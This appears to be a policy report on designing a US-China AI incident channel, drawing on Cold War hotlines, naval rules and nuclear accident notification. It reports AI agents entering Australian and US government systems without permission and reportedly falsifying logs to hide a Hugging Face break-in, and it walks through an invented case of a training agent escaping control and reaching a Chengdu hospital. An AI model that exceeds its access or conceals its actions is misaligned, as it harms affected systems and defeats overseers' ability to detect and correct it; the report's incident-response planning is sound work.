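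In its first year, the American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union. It later took on work for other agreements and more than 50 other countries and organisations. It sent and received about 6,260 notices in 2017 and 4,980 in 2022, based on adding up figures its director gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov. New START accounted for 2,073 of the 2022 notices.

Daily use keeps such a channel reliable. The operators test the link every two hours by contacting each other, so they soon discover any fault. They know the formats by habit, and the agencies that receive the notices know the notices are genuine. Officials have also approved this kind of message in advance, so sending one doesn't look like an alarm or a concession. When an unusual message arrives, the staff can recognize it at once.

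On 11 September 2001, the United States raised the alert level of its forces after the terrorist attacks. The Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down, so Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage sent a message through the centre that the alert was "not directed at Russia". The centre's founders had intended it for this kind of message, but President Vladimir Putin was unlikely to misread the alert, since he was the first foreign leader to telephone President George W. Bush and offer help.

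Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with an incident in January 1995. Norwegian scientists told the Russian foreign ministry that they were about to launch a research rocket, but the foreign ministry did not pass the notice on to the defence ministry or the radar operators. The operators detected the rocket, and President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering how to respond. Some specialists on Russian forces doubt that the danger was as great as this account suggests. Even so, it would have been better to send the notice to a centre inside the defence ministry.

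Gottemoeller and her co-author admit that there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented an accidental war. They judge the centres favourably, but Gottemoeller used to oversee the American one as a State Department official.

The link survived Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Both centres kept exchanging test messages and notices of missile launches, though they could do nothing about Moscow's deliberate nuclear threats. *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center* (Gamberini, 2024), written after an official visit in December 2024, still listed launch notices and cyber incidents among the American centre's subjects. But New START, the agreement that gave the centres' staff the most work together, was suspended in 2023 and has since expired. AI officials would start with even less to exchange, because no treaty gives them anything to report every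 day.

### Cyber warnings through a nuclear channel

In June 2013, Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on three communication links for cyber security. Their technical response teams would share information about malicious software. The risk reduction centres would carry questions and notices about serious incidents. The White House cyber coordinator and a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council would have a direct voice line for crises. The governments saved time by using existing staff and equipment.

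The Obama administration used the centres to send Russia a cyber warning on 31 October 2016, eight days before the presidential election. American intelligence agencies had accused Russia of stealing and leaking emails to interfere in the campaign. The administration told Moscow that international law applied to conduct in cyberspace and that the United States would hold Russia to it. Russia gave a noncommittal reply.

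American officials saw no Russian attempt to alter votes on election day, but WikiLeaks kept publishing stolen emails almost until the polls opened. Obama had already confronted Putin in person in September, and his government had publicly accused Russia in early October, so it is impossible to say what the third warning added. The channel gave Washington a formal way to protest, but it could not make Moscow abandon the operation.

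The cyber channel was also never used routinely. Gottemoeller and Zhukov report only 26 notices about cyber security from 2017 to 2022. That total includes notices under a separate European arrangement, which the United States first used to share its findings on the SolarWinds attack, a break-in through an American company's software. Governments schedule missile tests in advance, but a government that discovers a cyberattack has to decide whether to reveal what it knows, and it will face the same decision over an AI incident.

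### Rules for ships at sea

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships regularly followed and blocked each other, and sometimes collided. The two navies held talks in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, who headed the two navies, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972.

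The agreement regulates how the two countries' ships behave when they meet, but doesn't limit how many ships either country may have or where on the high seas they may go. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) lists the main rules. Ships must stay well clear of each other and must not hinder the other side's formations, and ships on surveillance must keep a safe distance. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships, and they must use agreed signals to show their intentions.

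According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two navies exchange information about incidents through naval attachés in the two capitals, and each normally gives three to five days' notice of dangerous activities. Once a year, officers from both navies meet to review the past year's incidents with charts and photographs. Because they are sailors discussing seamanship, they can admit a captain's mistake more easily than diplomats could. At the first review, they saw that civilian ships needed protection too, and a protocol of May 1973 banned simulated attacks on them.

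Pedrozo (2012) reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. This is the clearest before-and-after figure for any of these arrangements, but it doesn't prove that the rules caused the whole decline. American forces were leaving Vietnam, where the two navies had often operated close together, and relations between Washington and Moscow were improving. The count also depended on what crews chose to report.

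The agreement covered only the high seas. In February 1988, two American warships sailed through waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed, and Soviet ships rammed both. The rules were unclear in such disputed waters, according to a review that Air University published of naval historian David Winkler's book on the agreement. The two governments settled their dispute over such passages in a separate text in 1989.

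American and Russian delegations met in Washington in 2012 to celebrate the agreement's fortieth anniversary. Ten years later, with Russia at war in Ukraine, Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, suggested that the lack of a celebration might not be a bad thing, because an arrangement between navies is easier to keep going when politicians aren't paying attention to it.

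### The unanswered calls between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China announced a telephone link between their presidents in April 1998. It did not help much a year later, when American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Freeman and McFarland report that President Jiang Zemin refused to take President Bill Clinton's call for several days.

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the 24 Americans made an emergency landing at a Chinese base. The two countries had no defence hotline yet, so Ambassador Joseph Prueher telephoned the foreign ministry. He recalls in The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part I* (2026) that nobody there would take his calls until about nine in the evening, some 12 hours after the collision. He thinks the Chinese wanted a plan before they talked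 to anyone.

China's foreign minister at the time largely confirms this in *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States* (Tang, 2009). In his account, the party leadership set the general line and the tactics, and an official then delivered them to Prueher. Tang complains that at three o'clock that afternoon, before the two sides had spoken, the US Pacific Command published its own account on a website and demanded the return of the plane and crew without mentioning the missing pilot. Each government therefore came to the first conversation with a public or internal position to defend. China held the crew for 11 days. Prueher got some messages to President Jiang through two of Jiang's associates, whom he had taken care to meet before the crisis.

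The two defence ministries agreed on a direct link in February 2008. According to Knickmeyer's *'It just rang'* (2023), one capital sends the other a request for a call or video conference between senior officials, and the other side has 48 hours or more to answer. The officials may talk sooner if both sides want to. They speak on encrypted lines. The duty staff who take the request can't discuss the incident themselves.

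Eight months after the agreement, China suspended military dialogue over American arms sales to Taiwan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2009). In March 2009, Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the US Navy, told Knickmeyer that when the Americans called, "It just rang." The two sides spoke roughly 24 hours later. David Sedney, who negotiated the link, said that Chinese staff did answer test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. But when the subject was sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders, and nothing followed.

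The best-known refusal came on 4 February 2023, when China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, declined a call with his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin. The Pentagon had asked for the call minutes after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. *China rejects US call for phone talks* (Mo, 2023) quotes a Chinese military spokesman as saying that the shooting "did not create the due atmosphere" for a conversation. Beijing said it had repeatedly told Washington that the balloon was a civilian airship that had drifted off course. According to RSIS's *A Crisis in Communication*, American diplomats recall that China at first did not answer their questions and then released information slowly.

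American officials complain that China treats the line as a reward, which it withdraws when it is angry. Chinese analysts make a more considered objection, that a hotline makes American surveillance near the Chinese coast safer for the Americans and so encourages it. Freeman and McFarland sum up this argument as "seatbelts for speeders". Beijing argues that if the United States wants fewer incidents, it should fly fewer missions. On this view, answering the hotline would help Washington manage the results of behaviour that China wants to stop.

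The other reasons concern how China is governed. Leaders decide on a response together before anyone speaks to a foreigner, and a junior officer who improvises could be accused of foreign influence. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* lists four steps for a call, each of which needs approval: a request, an agreement to talk, a time and the conversation. China does accept some fast lines. The same article reports that Chinese officers along the disputed border with India can call their Indian counterparts immediately. Local commanders there have authority to discuss local problems.

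China also took an important American call in the autumn of 2020, when General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, used the link to assure his Chinese counterpart that President Donald Trump was not planning an attack before the election. Retired officers and other unofficial contacts had already told the Pentagon that Beijing was worried. The Jamestown Foundation concludes that China answers calls when it fears escalation and otherwise ignores them. This fits 2020 and 2023, but it would be very risky for an American official to treat silence as proof that Beijing was calm.

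### Warning other countries of a nuclear accident

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident covers accidents in one country that may harm people in another, a problem closer to a runaway AI system than the military confrontations described above. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until radiation had set off alarms at a power station in Sweden. Governments adopted the convention five months later.

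If an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could cross a border and affect safety in another country, a state must immediately tell the countries at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) what happened, when and where. It then supplies the likely cause, the size of the release, weather data, measurements and the steps it has taken to protect people. Each member names a contact point that is available at all times. The United States and China are both members, so they already have a legal duty to warn each other of one kind of technological accident.

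The convention sets no radiation level above which states must report an accident. It also doesn't require them to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear powers said they would report these voluntarily.

On 11 March 2011, the day of the earthquake and tsunami, Japanese regulators told the IAEA that the Fukushima Daiichi plant was in trouble, and the agency passed their reports to other governments. Understanding the accident took much longer. Japan first rated it 4 on the seven-point international scale, then 5, and only on 12 April raised it to 7, the same rating as Chernobyl. Early in April the plant's operator released thousands of tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the sea, and South Korea complained that it had received no proper warning. Japan later acknowledged that it had not given its neighbours adequate notice.

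Japan sent the IAEA prompt notices about the Fukushima accident in 2011, but it had little to gain from hiding an accident that television crews were filming. The IAEA could do little more than relay what the Japanese government told it. That September, its members asked it to provide its own analysis and forecasts in future emergencies.

In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that comes from nuclear fuel, but no country ever gave notice of an accident. Most scientific studies traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant. Russia denied that an accident had taken place there. The amounts reaching Europe were too small to be dangerous, so a government could also have argued that they fell below the convention's threshold.

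### What the working channels had in common

| Channel | Regular traffic | Can duty staff act alone? | Record under stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington-Moscow hotline | Tests | No, messages go to the leaders | Leaders used it in several crises, sometimes for threats |
| Risk reduction centres | Thousands of notices a year until 2023 | Yes, for agreed types of notice | Carried a reassurance in 2001 and kept working after 2022 |
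| US-Russia cyber notices | Hardly any | No | One well-known warning, with no clear effect |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Signals between ships and a yearly review | Yes, captains follow the rules themselves | Fewer incidents on the high seas, and a collision outside them |
| US-China defence link | Tests and greetings | No | China often declined to talk, but took a call in 2020 |
| Nuclear accident convention | Exercises and updates | Partly, since governments decide what to report | Prompt notices in 2011, none in 2017 |

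Channels seem to work best when officials have decided in advance what junior staff may send or do. Both sides must also want the information. Russia wanted to know why American forces were on alert in 2001, and China wanted to know whether an attack was coming in 2020. China had less to gain from a call about a balloon that the United States had already destroyed.

Regular traffic helps, but the US-China defence link shows that it isn't enough. The operators answered tests for years but had no authority to say anything during a real incident. A successful test of an AI line would therefore show only that the equipment works and someone is there to answer. Officials would learn more from a rehearsal in which the person on duty has to pass on bad news.

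This evidence is weak. Governments keep most messages secret, and nobody can know what would have happened if the public ones had not been sent. Much of the favourable evidence comes from former officials who ran these channels, and most accounts of China not answering calls come from frustrated Americans. There are also only a few cases, and the channels differ in ways unrelated to their design. The United States and the Soviet Union had nuclear forces of similar size and had frightened each other badly in 1962. China has long had the weaker armed forces and has seen more value in keeping the Americans uncertain, so even an exact copy of the US-Soviet arrangements might not have worked with Beijing.

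## Designing the AI incident channel

Neither Washington nor Beijing has said what a duty officer on the AI line could send without approval. The two governments need to define "incident" first, since the threshold, the message form and the staffing all depend on that definition.

### What counts as an incident

The most detailed public proposal is Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a preview of research at IAPS, an American think tank. It defines an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The definition excludes gradual problems, such as a slow decline in a model's performance.

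This definition would leave out much of what happened in 2026. OpenAI's agent entered the Australian health statistics service on 18 June. The company learned of it in August, and the Australian government heard on 10 September, 84 days after the event. The incident required no large-scale response because there was no known harm to patients. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, OpenAI's agents also got into several US government sites, and similar reports about other laboratories followed. VOA reported that the July break-in at Hugging Face was larger and that the agents tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs.

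In all these cases an AI agent entered computers without permission, and no physical injury is known to have resulted. Paul Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that such unauthorised access in either country would likely trigger a warning.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, defines AI incidents much more broadly. Its 2024 definition includes human rights violations and harm to communities, and a separate category, "hazards", covers events that could plausibly lead to an incident. This breadth suits a public database, but Washington and Beijing would argue for years about which human rights violations to report to each other.

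Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divides possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. The distinction matters for the response, but the affected country often can't tell which has happened in the first few hours. Elmgren and Koh would send clearly hostile acts by a state to other channels, which is sensible once somebody knows that a state was responsible. The definition of an incident should therefore depend on what staff can observe, and intent can be assessed later. An incident could be any event in which an AI system harms people or property in the other country, enters computers there without permission, or is likely to do either.

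### Setting the threshold

A broad definition needs a threshold to keep minor cases off the emergency line. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm. An undated policy memo, *Incident reporting*, proposes a much lower threshold. Governments would report death or serious harm to more than one person, serious disruption of critical infrastructure lasting more than an hour, or losses above $200,000, which many ordinary frauds exceed.

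The developer who sees a danger first may never see the damage, which weakens any threshold based on harm. A company knows when someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, but not what the thieves do with them. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, therefore list three events that should trigger a warning before anyone confirms harm: theft of weights, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a developer's loss of control over a system. They borrowed the idea from the World Health Organization, whose members must report even a single case of smallpox.

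The eight criteria were tested on ten incidents and variations of them. Five incidents qualified for international coordination, two for a milder alert and three for neither. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. But one of the three excluded incidents was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, and both Washington and Beijing would surely want to hear about such a plot if it threatened them. Psychological harm from chatbots was also escalated, because the criteria group many small cases together. That may be right for a regulator, but an emergency call does little about harm that builds up over months.

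The channel could use two levels of message and leave the rest to the deputies' monthly meeting.

| Level | What triggers it | Deadline after the desk learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A system out of its developer's control that can reach the other country; theft of a frontier model; credible use of a model to make weapons of mass destruction; unexplained AI activity in essential services or nuclear command | Two hours |
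| Notice | Unauthorised access that has stopped; a near miss that other developers could repeat | 72 hours |
| Monthly meeting | Ordinary criminal misuse; slow or cumulative harm | The next meeting |

None of the warning triggers requires proof of damage. The notice level would cover the Australian case, had the victim been Chinese.

Nobody has published a count that shows how many messages such a desk would handle, so any estimate has to start from guesses. Suppose ten developers across the two countries each find six break-ins by AI agents and 60 cases of serious criminal misuse a year. If a third of the break-ins and a quarter of the misuse cases affect the other country, a low threshold that covers all of these cross-border cases would produce 170 messages a year, 20 about break-ins and 150 about misuse. If one in 50 of those cases involves deaths, disruption of essential services or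 a system still out of control, a high threshold limited to such cases would produce three or four. These totals could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, so the range is about 60 to 500 messages a year for the low threshold and one to ten for the high one.

Staff handling 170 messages a year would get regular practice, but mostly on fraud cases that police could handle. With only three a year, they would forget the procedure between incidents. The two-level design would give them about 20 notices and a few warnings a year, still too few to keep them in practice without drills. California must begin publishing anonymised yearly summaries of critical AI incidents by 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review. These will be the first official figures for checking such guesses, though they will cover only very serious cases.

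### When a government would choose to warn

Even with an agreed threshold, a government has to decide whether to keep its promise. It has a reason to warn when the expected harm averted exceeds the cost of disclosure. In symbols:

p × (wA + R) > C

p is the probability that the incident is real and has reached the other country. A is the damage a warning would prevent there, and w is the weight the sender gives to a dollar of foreign damage compared with a dollar of its own. R is the expected cost to the sender, if the incident is real, of being blamed for an attack because it kept quiet. C is the cost of disclosure, including embarrassment and what the message reveals. All figures in the table are invented.

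| Situation | p | w | A | R | Left side | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender counts foreign damage fully | 0.3 | 1 | $400m | $0 | $120m | $20m | Warn |
| Sender counts it at one-tenth | 0.3 | 0.1 | $400m | $0 | $12m | $20m | Keep quiet |
| The same sender also fears blame | 0.3 | 0.1 | $400m | $40m | $24m | $20m | Warn |
| No fear of blame, but a form that reveals less | 0.3 | 0.1 | $400m | $0 | $12m | $5m | Warn |
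| Sender fears blame but waits a day to be surer | 0.9 | 0.1 | $50m | $5m | $9m | $20m | Keep quiet |

Rivals probably give little weight to each other's losses, as in the second row. The next two rows show what could still lead them to warn each other: fear that the other side will mistake an accident for an attack, and a message that reveals little. Drafters can't do much about that fear, but they control how much the message reveals.

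Governments should send a warning while the facts are still uncertain, as the last row shows. After a day the sender is three times as confident, but most of the damage is done and the other side has already decided whom to blame. However, if governments warn whenever p reaches 0.3, up to seven in ten warnings will be false alarms, and both sides have to accept this beforehand.

A duty officer could not estimate these quantities in the middle of the night. The inequality is more useful to the people who write the threshold. They should also consider a benefit it leaves out, which is that a government that gives a warning is more likely to receive one later.

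### What developers must report at home

Triolo put domestic reporting rules first because a government can't pass on information it doesn't have. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, also treat domestic reporting as the more urgent problem, since neither country's companies currently supply the information the channel would need. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and bills that would require this have stalled in Congress. The voluntary White House accord of September doesn't require reports to regulators or set deadlines for them. Analysts in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* listed the lack of private-sector involvement among their doubts about the channel.

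That leaves state, European and Chinese rules, which lawmakers and regulators wrote for other purposes.

| Rules | Main threshold | Deadline | Would they cover a harmless break-in abroad by an agent in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer that materially raises such a risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Probably not, unless the agent also deceived its developer |
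| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Close to California's after amendments in 2026 | 72 hours | Probably not |
| EU, AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights; the code adds serious cyber breaches | Under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cyber breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for most other harm | Uncertain, since the Act largely exempts models not yet on the market |
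| China, cyber incident rules, in force since November 2025 | Serious incidents on networks in China, for example losses above 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000) | One hour for critical infrastructure; four hours for most other operators | Probably not, since they deal with the network that suffers the incident |

California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Gomez and colleagues point out that a serious incident can fall far below those thresholds. They also found that only the law's trigger for a model deceiving its developer clearly applies before anyone is harmed.

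The deadlines are also too long for a warning between governments. Reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The state may share them with the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Washington could not run an emergency desk on reports that arrive two weeks late and that California does not have to share.

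In the Australian case, even a short deadline would have removed only part of the delay. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August, so 44 to 74 of the 84 days had passed before it knew. If it found out on the last day of the month, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 15 September, five days after Australia was told. Most of the improvement would have to come from better monitoring of agents during training.

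China's deadlines are far shorter. The regulator's 2023 draft would have given every operator one hour to report a serious incident, according to the regulatory review *AI Incident Reporting*, and the final rules relaxed that deadline for most operators. Chinese officials are therefore used to receiving fast reports, but those reports cover attacks on Chinese networks. A Shanghai laboratory whose agent broke into a hospital in Ohio might have no clear duty to tell anyone. Lee and Hedlin add that many of China's best technical people work in research institutes that can't demand a company's internal records.

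Each government also needs a rule that a developer must telephone the national desk at once if it suspects that one of its systems is out of control or has entered computers abroad without permission. The developer should send a written report within 24 hours and keep the logs. The Cyberspace Administration could probably issue this as a regulation. The White House could ask companies to promise the same in their existing voluntary testing agreements with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Such a promise can take effect sooner than a law, but a company with something embarrassing to report can ignore it.

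Neither approach covers models that anyone can download. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it may never learn that a gang is misusing them. For such models, the first government to discover the misuse should send the warning, wherever the model came from.

### Staffing the desk

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end with technical support from CAISI. The department already hosts the nuclear risk reduction centre. In China, they would pair the foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration, or let the latter lead. They prefer civilian bodies because political disputes usually disrupt military contacts first.

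Treasury can still lead the dialogue under this arrangement if the technical deputy manages the desk at the State Department. The president would have to put this division of responsibilities in writing, because Asia Society lists nine American bodies with some role in frontier AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for diplomacy with China on AI risk.

A desk staffed around the clock covers 168 hours a week, so filling one post takes about five people, allowing for leave and training. Each shift needs two people, one fluent in the other country's language and one who understands AI agents, so each capital needs about ten people, with engineers on call. At an assumed $200,000 each, the American team would cost $2 million a year. That is a small sum for a government, but it is about 13% of CAISI's annual budget, which Lee and Hedlin put at $15 million.

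Experts disagree about which channel should handle military cases. Lawfare argues for an AI hotline that covers civilian and military systems, or an explicit agreement to discuss AI over existing hotlines. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would adapt existing defence channels to military AI in the physical world. The civilian desk should follow the model mandate and be the first to receive unclear cases, since nobody may know in the first hour whether a failing system is military.

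### The message and the clock

The first message should be short enough for a tired officer to complete in 15 minutes. In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 items, seven of them mandatory. The framework could help with the later written report but is far too long for a warning. According to Counsel Stack, California asks for only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model.

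An incident report for a regulator explains what happened. A government receiving a report through the channel also needs to know what to do, so the form should include the addresses or systems to check, whether the activity is continuing, and when the next message will come. Officials can translate the form's headings and standard answers in advance.

The desk needs a second form, for questions. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI says it concluded only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. When the victim discovers an incident first, its government should be able to send the technical details to the other government and ask whether an AI system from that country was responsible.

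| Step | Time limit | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge receipt | 15 minutes | Duty officer |
| Say whether the activity is visible, or answer a question as far as possible | 2 hours | Duty officer and engineer |
| Send updates | Every 6 hours until the incident ends | Duty officer |
| Send a written account | 30 days | Technical deputy |

The 48-hour window in *Incident reporting* would be too long for an AI agent that is still moving between computers. The 15-minute limit covers only acknowledging receipt, because Beijing would not answer a request for substance that quickly. Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* warns that Chinese officials are reluctant to pass bad news upward, and that American leaders may misread a slow reply. An acknowledgement that needs nobody's approval would help prevent that misreading. The reluctance to report bad news is harder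 to address, and a Chinese duty officer will need a written order from the top leadership that protects him when he does so.

### What a government may withhold

A rival can learn from a warning what a model can do and which defences failed against it. No American laboratory will want details of its newest system to reach Beijing. The Straits Times reported that on 8 September three US government agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, and that China denied the accusation.

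The sender should be free to leave out the company's name, the model's design and abilities, the method of entry, and how the activity was detected. It should have to include the time, the systems affected, whether the activity is continuing, and how to recognise it. With that information a hospital can disconnect an affected server, but without the method of entry it can't tell whether the same weakness exists elsewhere in its network.

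Information about flaws in widely used software is the hardest to share safely. A hospital needs to know about a flaw to protect itself, but an intelligence service could use the same information to attack others. Since 2021 Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and some Western researchers suspect that the security services see those reports. The safer course is to immediately send the addresses to block, and to withhold details of the flaw until the software's maker has a patch.

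Intelligence agencies will sometimes refuse to release even the affected addresses, because the list would show what they monitor. The desk could then just ask the other side to inspect a certain type of system. This would be less useful than a list of addresses, but better than sending nothing if lives were at risk.

### When to call the leaders

Sisson told VOA that communication should quickly reach both leaders if an incident affects nuclear command-and-control systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Officials should also put in writing that the desk alerts the president's staff if people are dying, if either country's armed forces raise their alert level because of the incident, or if a warning goes unacknowledged for an hour.

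In other cases, leaders should not be involved. A call between presidents turns a technical fault into a political event, and each would want aides to prepare a position before speaking. The duty officer can inform the political leads when sending a warning, but shouldn't have to wait for their reply.

### An invented incident, hour by hour

On 13 April 2027, an engineer at an American AI company notices that an agent in a training run has been contacting computers it has no permission to use. It is 22:00 in Washington and 10:00 the next morning in Beijing.

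| Hours after discovery | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The company stops the training run. |
| 0:40 | Engineers find that two copies of the agent may still be running on rented computers elsewhere. One has connected to a hospital network in Chengdu. |
| 1:00 | The company telephones the American desk. |
| 1:30 | The duty officer and an on-call engineer agree that the case meets the warning threshold, since the system is out of control and has reached China. |
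| 1:45 | The officer sends the first message and informs the political leads. |
| 1:55 | Beijing acknowledges it. |
| 3:15 | Beijing replies that the hospital's appointment system has been failing all morning. Local security officers had suspected a foreign intelligence operation. The hospital disconnects the server. |
| 4:00 | Beijing asks for the name of the model. Washington declines but supplies two more addresses. |
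| 6:00 | The hosting company shuts down both copies. |
| 7:45 | Washington sends its first scheduled update and asks whether the traffic has stopped. |
| 9:00 | Beijing confirms that it has. |
| 24:00 | Both desks mark the incident as contained and start work on the written account. |

The first message might read as follows.

> **WARNING. REAL INCIDENT, NOT A DRILL.** Number US-2027-003. Sent 14 April 2027, 03:45 UTC.
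>
> 1. **What is happening:** An SI system that an American company was training is active outside the company's control. It has connected to a hospital network in Chengdu.
> 2. **Status:** Continuing. Two copies may be running.
> 3. **Certainty:** The connection is confirmed. We do not know of any damage.
> 4. **Where to look:** Traffic from the four addresses in the annex since 01:10 UTC.
> 5. **Action taken:** The company stopped the training run at 02:00 UTC. We have asked the hosting company to shut down the copies.
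> 6. **Request:** Block the four addresses, keep your logs and tell us whether the traffic stops.
> 7. **Origin:** No U.S. government agency directed this activity. This warning is not an admission of fault.
> 8. **Next message:** By 09:45 UTC, or sooner if the situation changes.

Nobody calls either president, because patients lose appointments but not emergency care. If the emergency department had closed, the desks would have told the leaders' staff at once.

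The timetable is optimistic in two places. The company discovers the problem within an hour of the first connection, whereas OpenAI took weeks in the Australian case. The Chinese officer also takes only 80 minutes to reply with an embarrassing fact about a Chinese hospital, when a cautious official might have spent the day seeking permission. The seventh line of the message is probably the most valuable. The security officers in Chengdu have no proof that it is true, but they can watch whether the traffic stops as Washington says it will.

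### False alarms and deliberate misuse

The desk needs a standard message for withdrawing a warning, which the sender should issue as soon as it knows the warning was wrong. Neither government should publish the other's false alarms, since an officer who expects public ridicule will delay a warning until he or she is certain. If false alarms become so frequent that the receiving side stops reacting, the deputies can raise the threshold for sending warnings at a monthly meeting.

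A government could also misuse the channel deliberately. The most worrying case is an intelligence agency that breaks into a network, gets caught, and has its government report a runaway AI agent. The receiving side can test this excuse to some extent. If the accident is real, the activity should stop when the sender says it has, and the developer should have logs that support the written account. The excuse may work once, but a government that reported three similar accidents in the same defence ministry would not be believed. The rules should also state that a warning doesn't limit the other side's right to block the activity and investigate it.

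Questions can also be abused. Beijing or Washington could send dozens of "Is this yours?" messages to learn which intrusions the other's agencies know about. Each question should include technical evidence of an actual intrusion, and "we do not know" should always be an acceptable answer. The deputies should keep accusations about copied models or espionage off the line.

### Drills

Besides ordering daily test messages, the deputies could check the staff's judgement by giving both desks the same ten short, invented cases and having each decide separately whether to send a warning, a notice or nothing. If the desks agree on only six, the deputies can use the other four to find which words in the threshold need work. Gomez and colleagues walked through past cases in a similar way. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, by Gomez and Machado, explains that this can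 expose thresholds that look clear in a legal text but that nobody can apply under time pressure.

The desks should rehearse a whole incident twice a year. At least one developer from each country should take part, because much of the delay may occur before a government hears about an incident. The rehearsal should start at an inconvenient hour and require each duty officer to tell the other side something embarrassing. Every message should include the word "drill" in both languages, and the two sides should agree on a phrase that stops the exercise if a real incident begins. Godek and Elmgren also propose that the two sides consult after each real incident and review it, which would give the deputies better material for the next rehearsal than an invented scenario.

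## Joint technical work the counterparts can take on

When the deputies review a real incident, they will soon face questions they can't answer through a warning line. They may ask how the developer had tested the agent, or whether the other country's tests would have caught the fault. Working on such questions together requires sharing more information than a warning contains. The table lists five kinds of joint work, from least to most sensitive.

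| Step | What it reveals | Who gains most | Legal obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | Which risks each government takes seriously | Both, since warnings depend on the terms | Almost none |
| Exchange of published testing methods | Little that is not already public | The side with less testing experience | Few, if officials keep to published material |
| Parallel tests of the same public model | How good each side's testers are | Both, and anyone who uses the model | Controls on unpublished tools and weapons-related questions |
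| Common standards for release | What each government demands of its companies | Users in both countries | No general US testing law to build on |
| Checks on a promise | Possibly the size, location and security of data centres | The side with more doubts about the other | Export controls and secrecy laws in both countries |

American export controls generally don't cover published information, but showing a Chinese engineer controlled, unpublished technology can count as an export, even within the United States. Since 2011, annual spending laws have also restricted bilateral work with China by NASA and the White House science office. In China, a 2023 amendment extended the counter-espionage law to documents and data that bear on national security and interests. That category is so broad that a careful researcher would want written permission before sharing even routine material.

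### Shared terms

After the Shenzhen meeting, a reporter asked Trump what minimal safeguards on AI would mean, and he replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

*玉渊谭天丨摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (卢, 2026), an article from a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster, proposes that the dialogue start with joint work on classifying and grading AI risks, before moving to rules for reporting incidents. China's cyber security standards committee sorts risks into three groups: those inside the technology, those from using it, and those that follow from its use. A list from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has seven groups, including discrimination, privacy and misuse. The article says the two sides mean different things by a "major risk" because the Americans worry about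 a catastrophe for humanity, while the Chinese worry about concrete harm in everyday use.

This contrast is overstated, because China's guidance now covers models that escape from test environments. But the practical point is sound, and the deputies could address it with a bilingual glossary of about 20 terms, each with an example of what it includes and excludes. "Loss of control" might include an agent that keeps running after its developer has tried to stop it, but exclude a chatbot that gives a rude answer. The glossary would reveal only each government's priorities, which are mostly public.

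### What cooperation can give away

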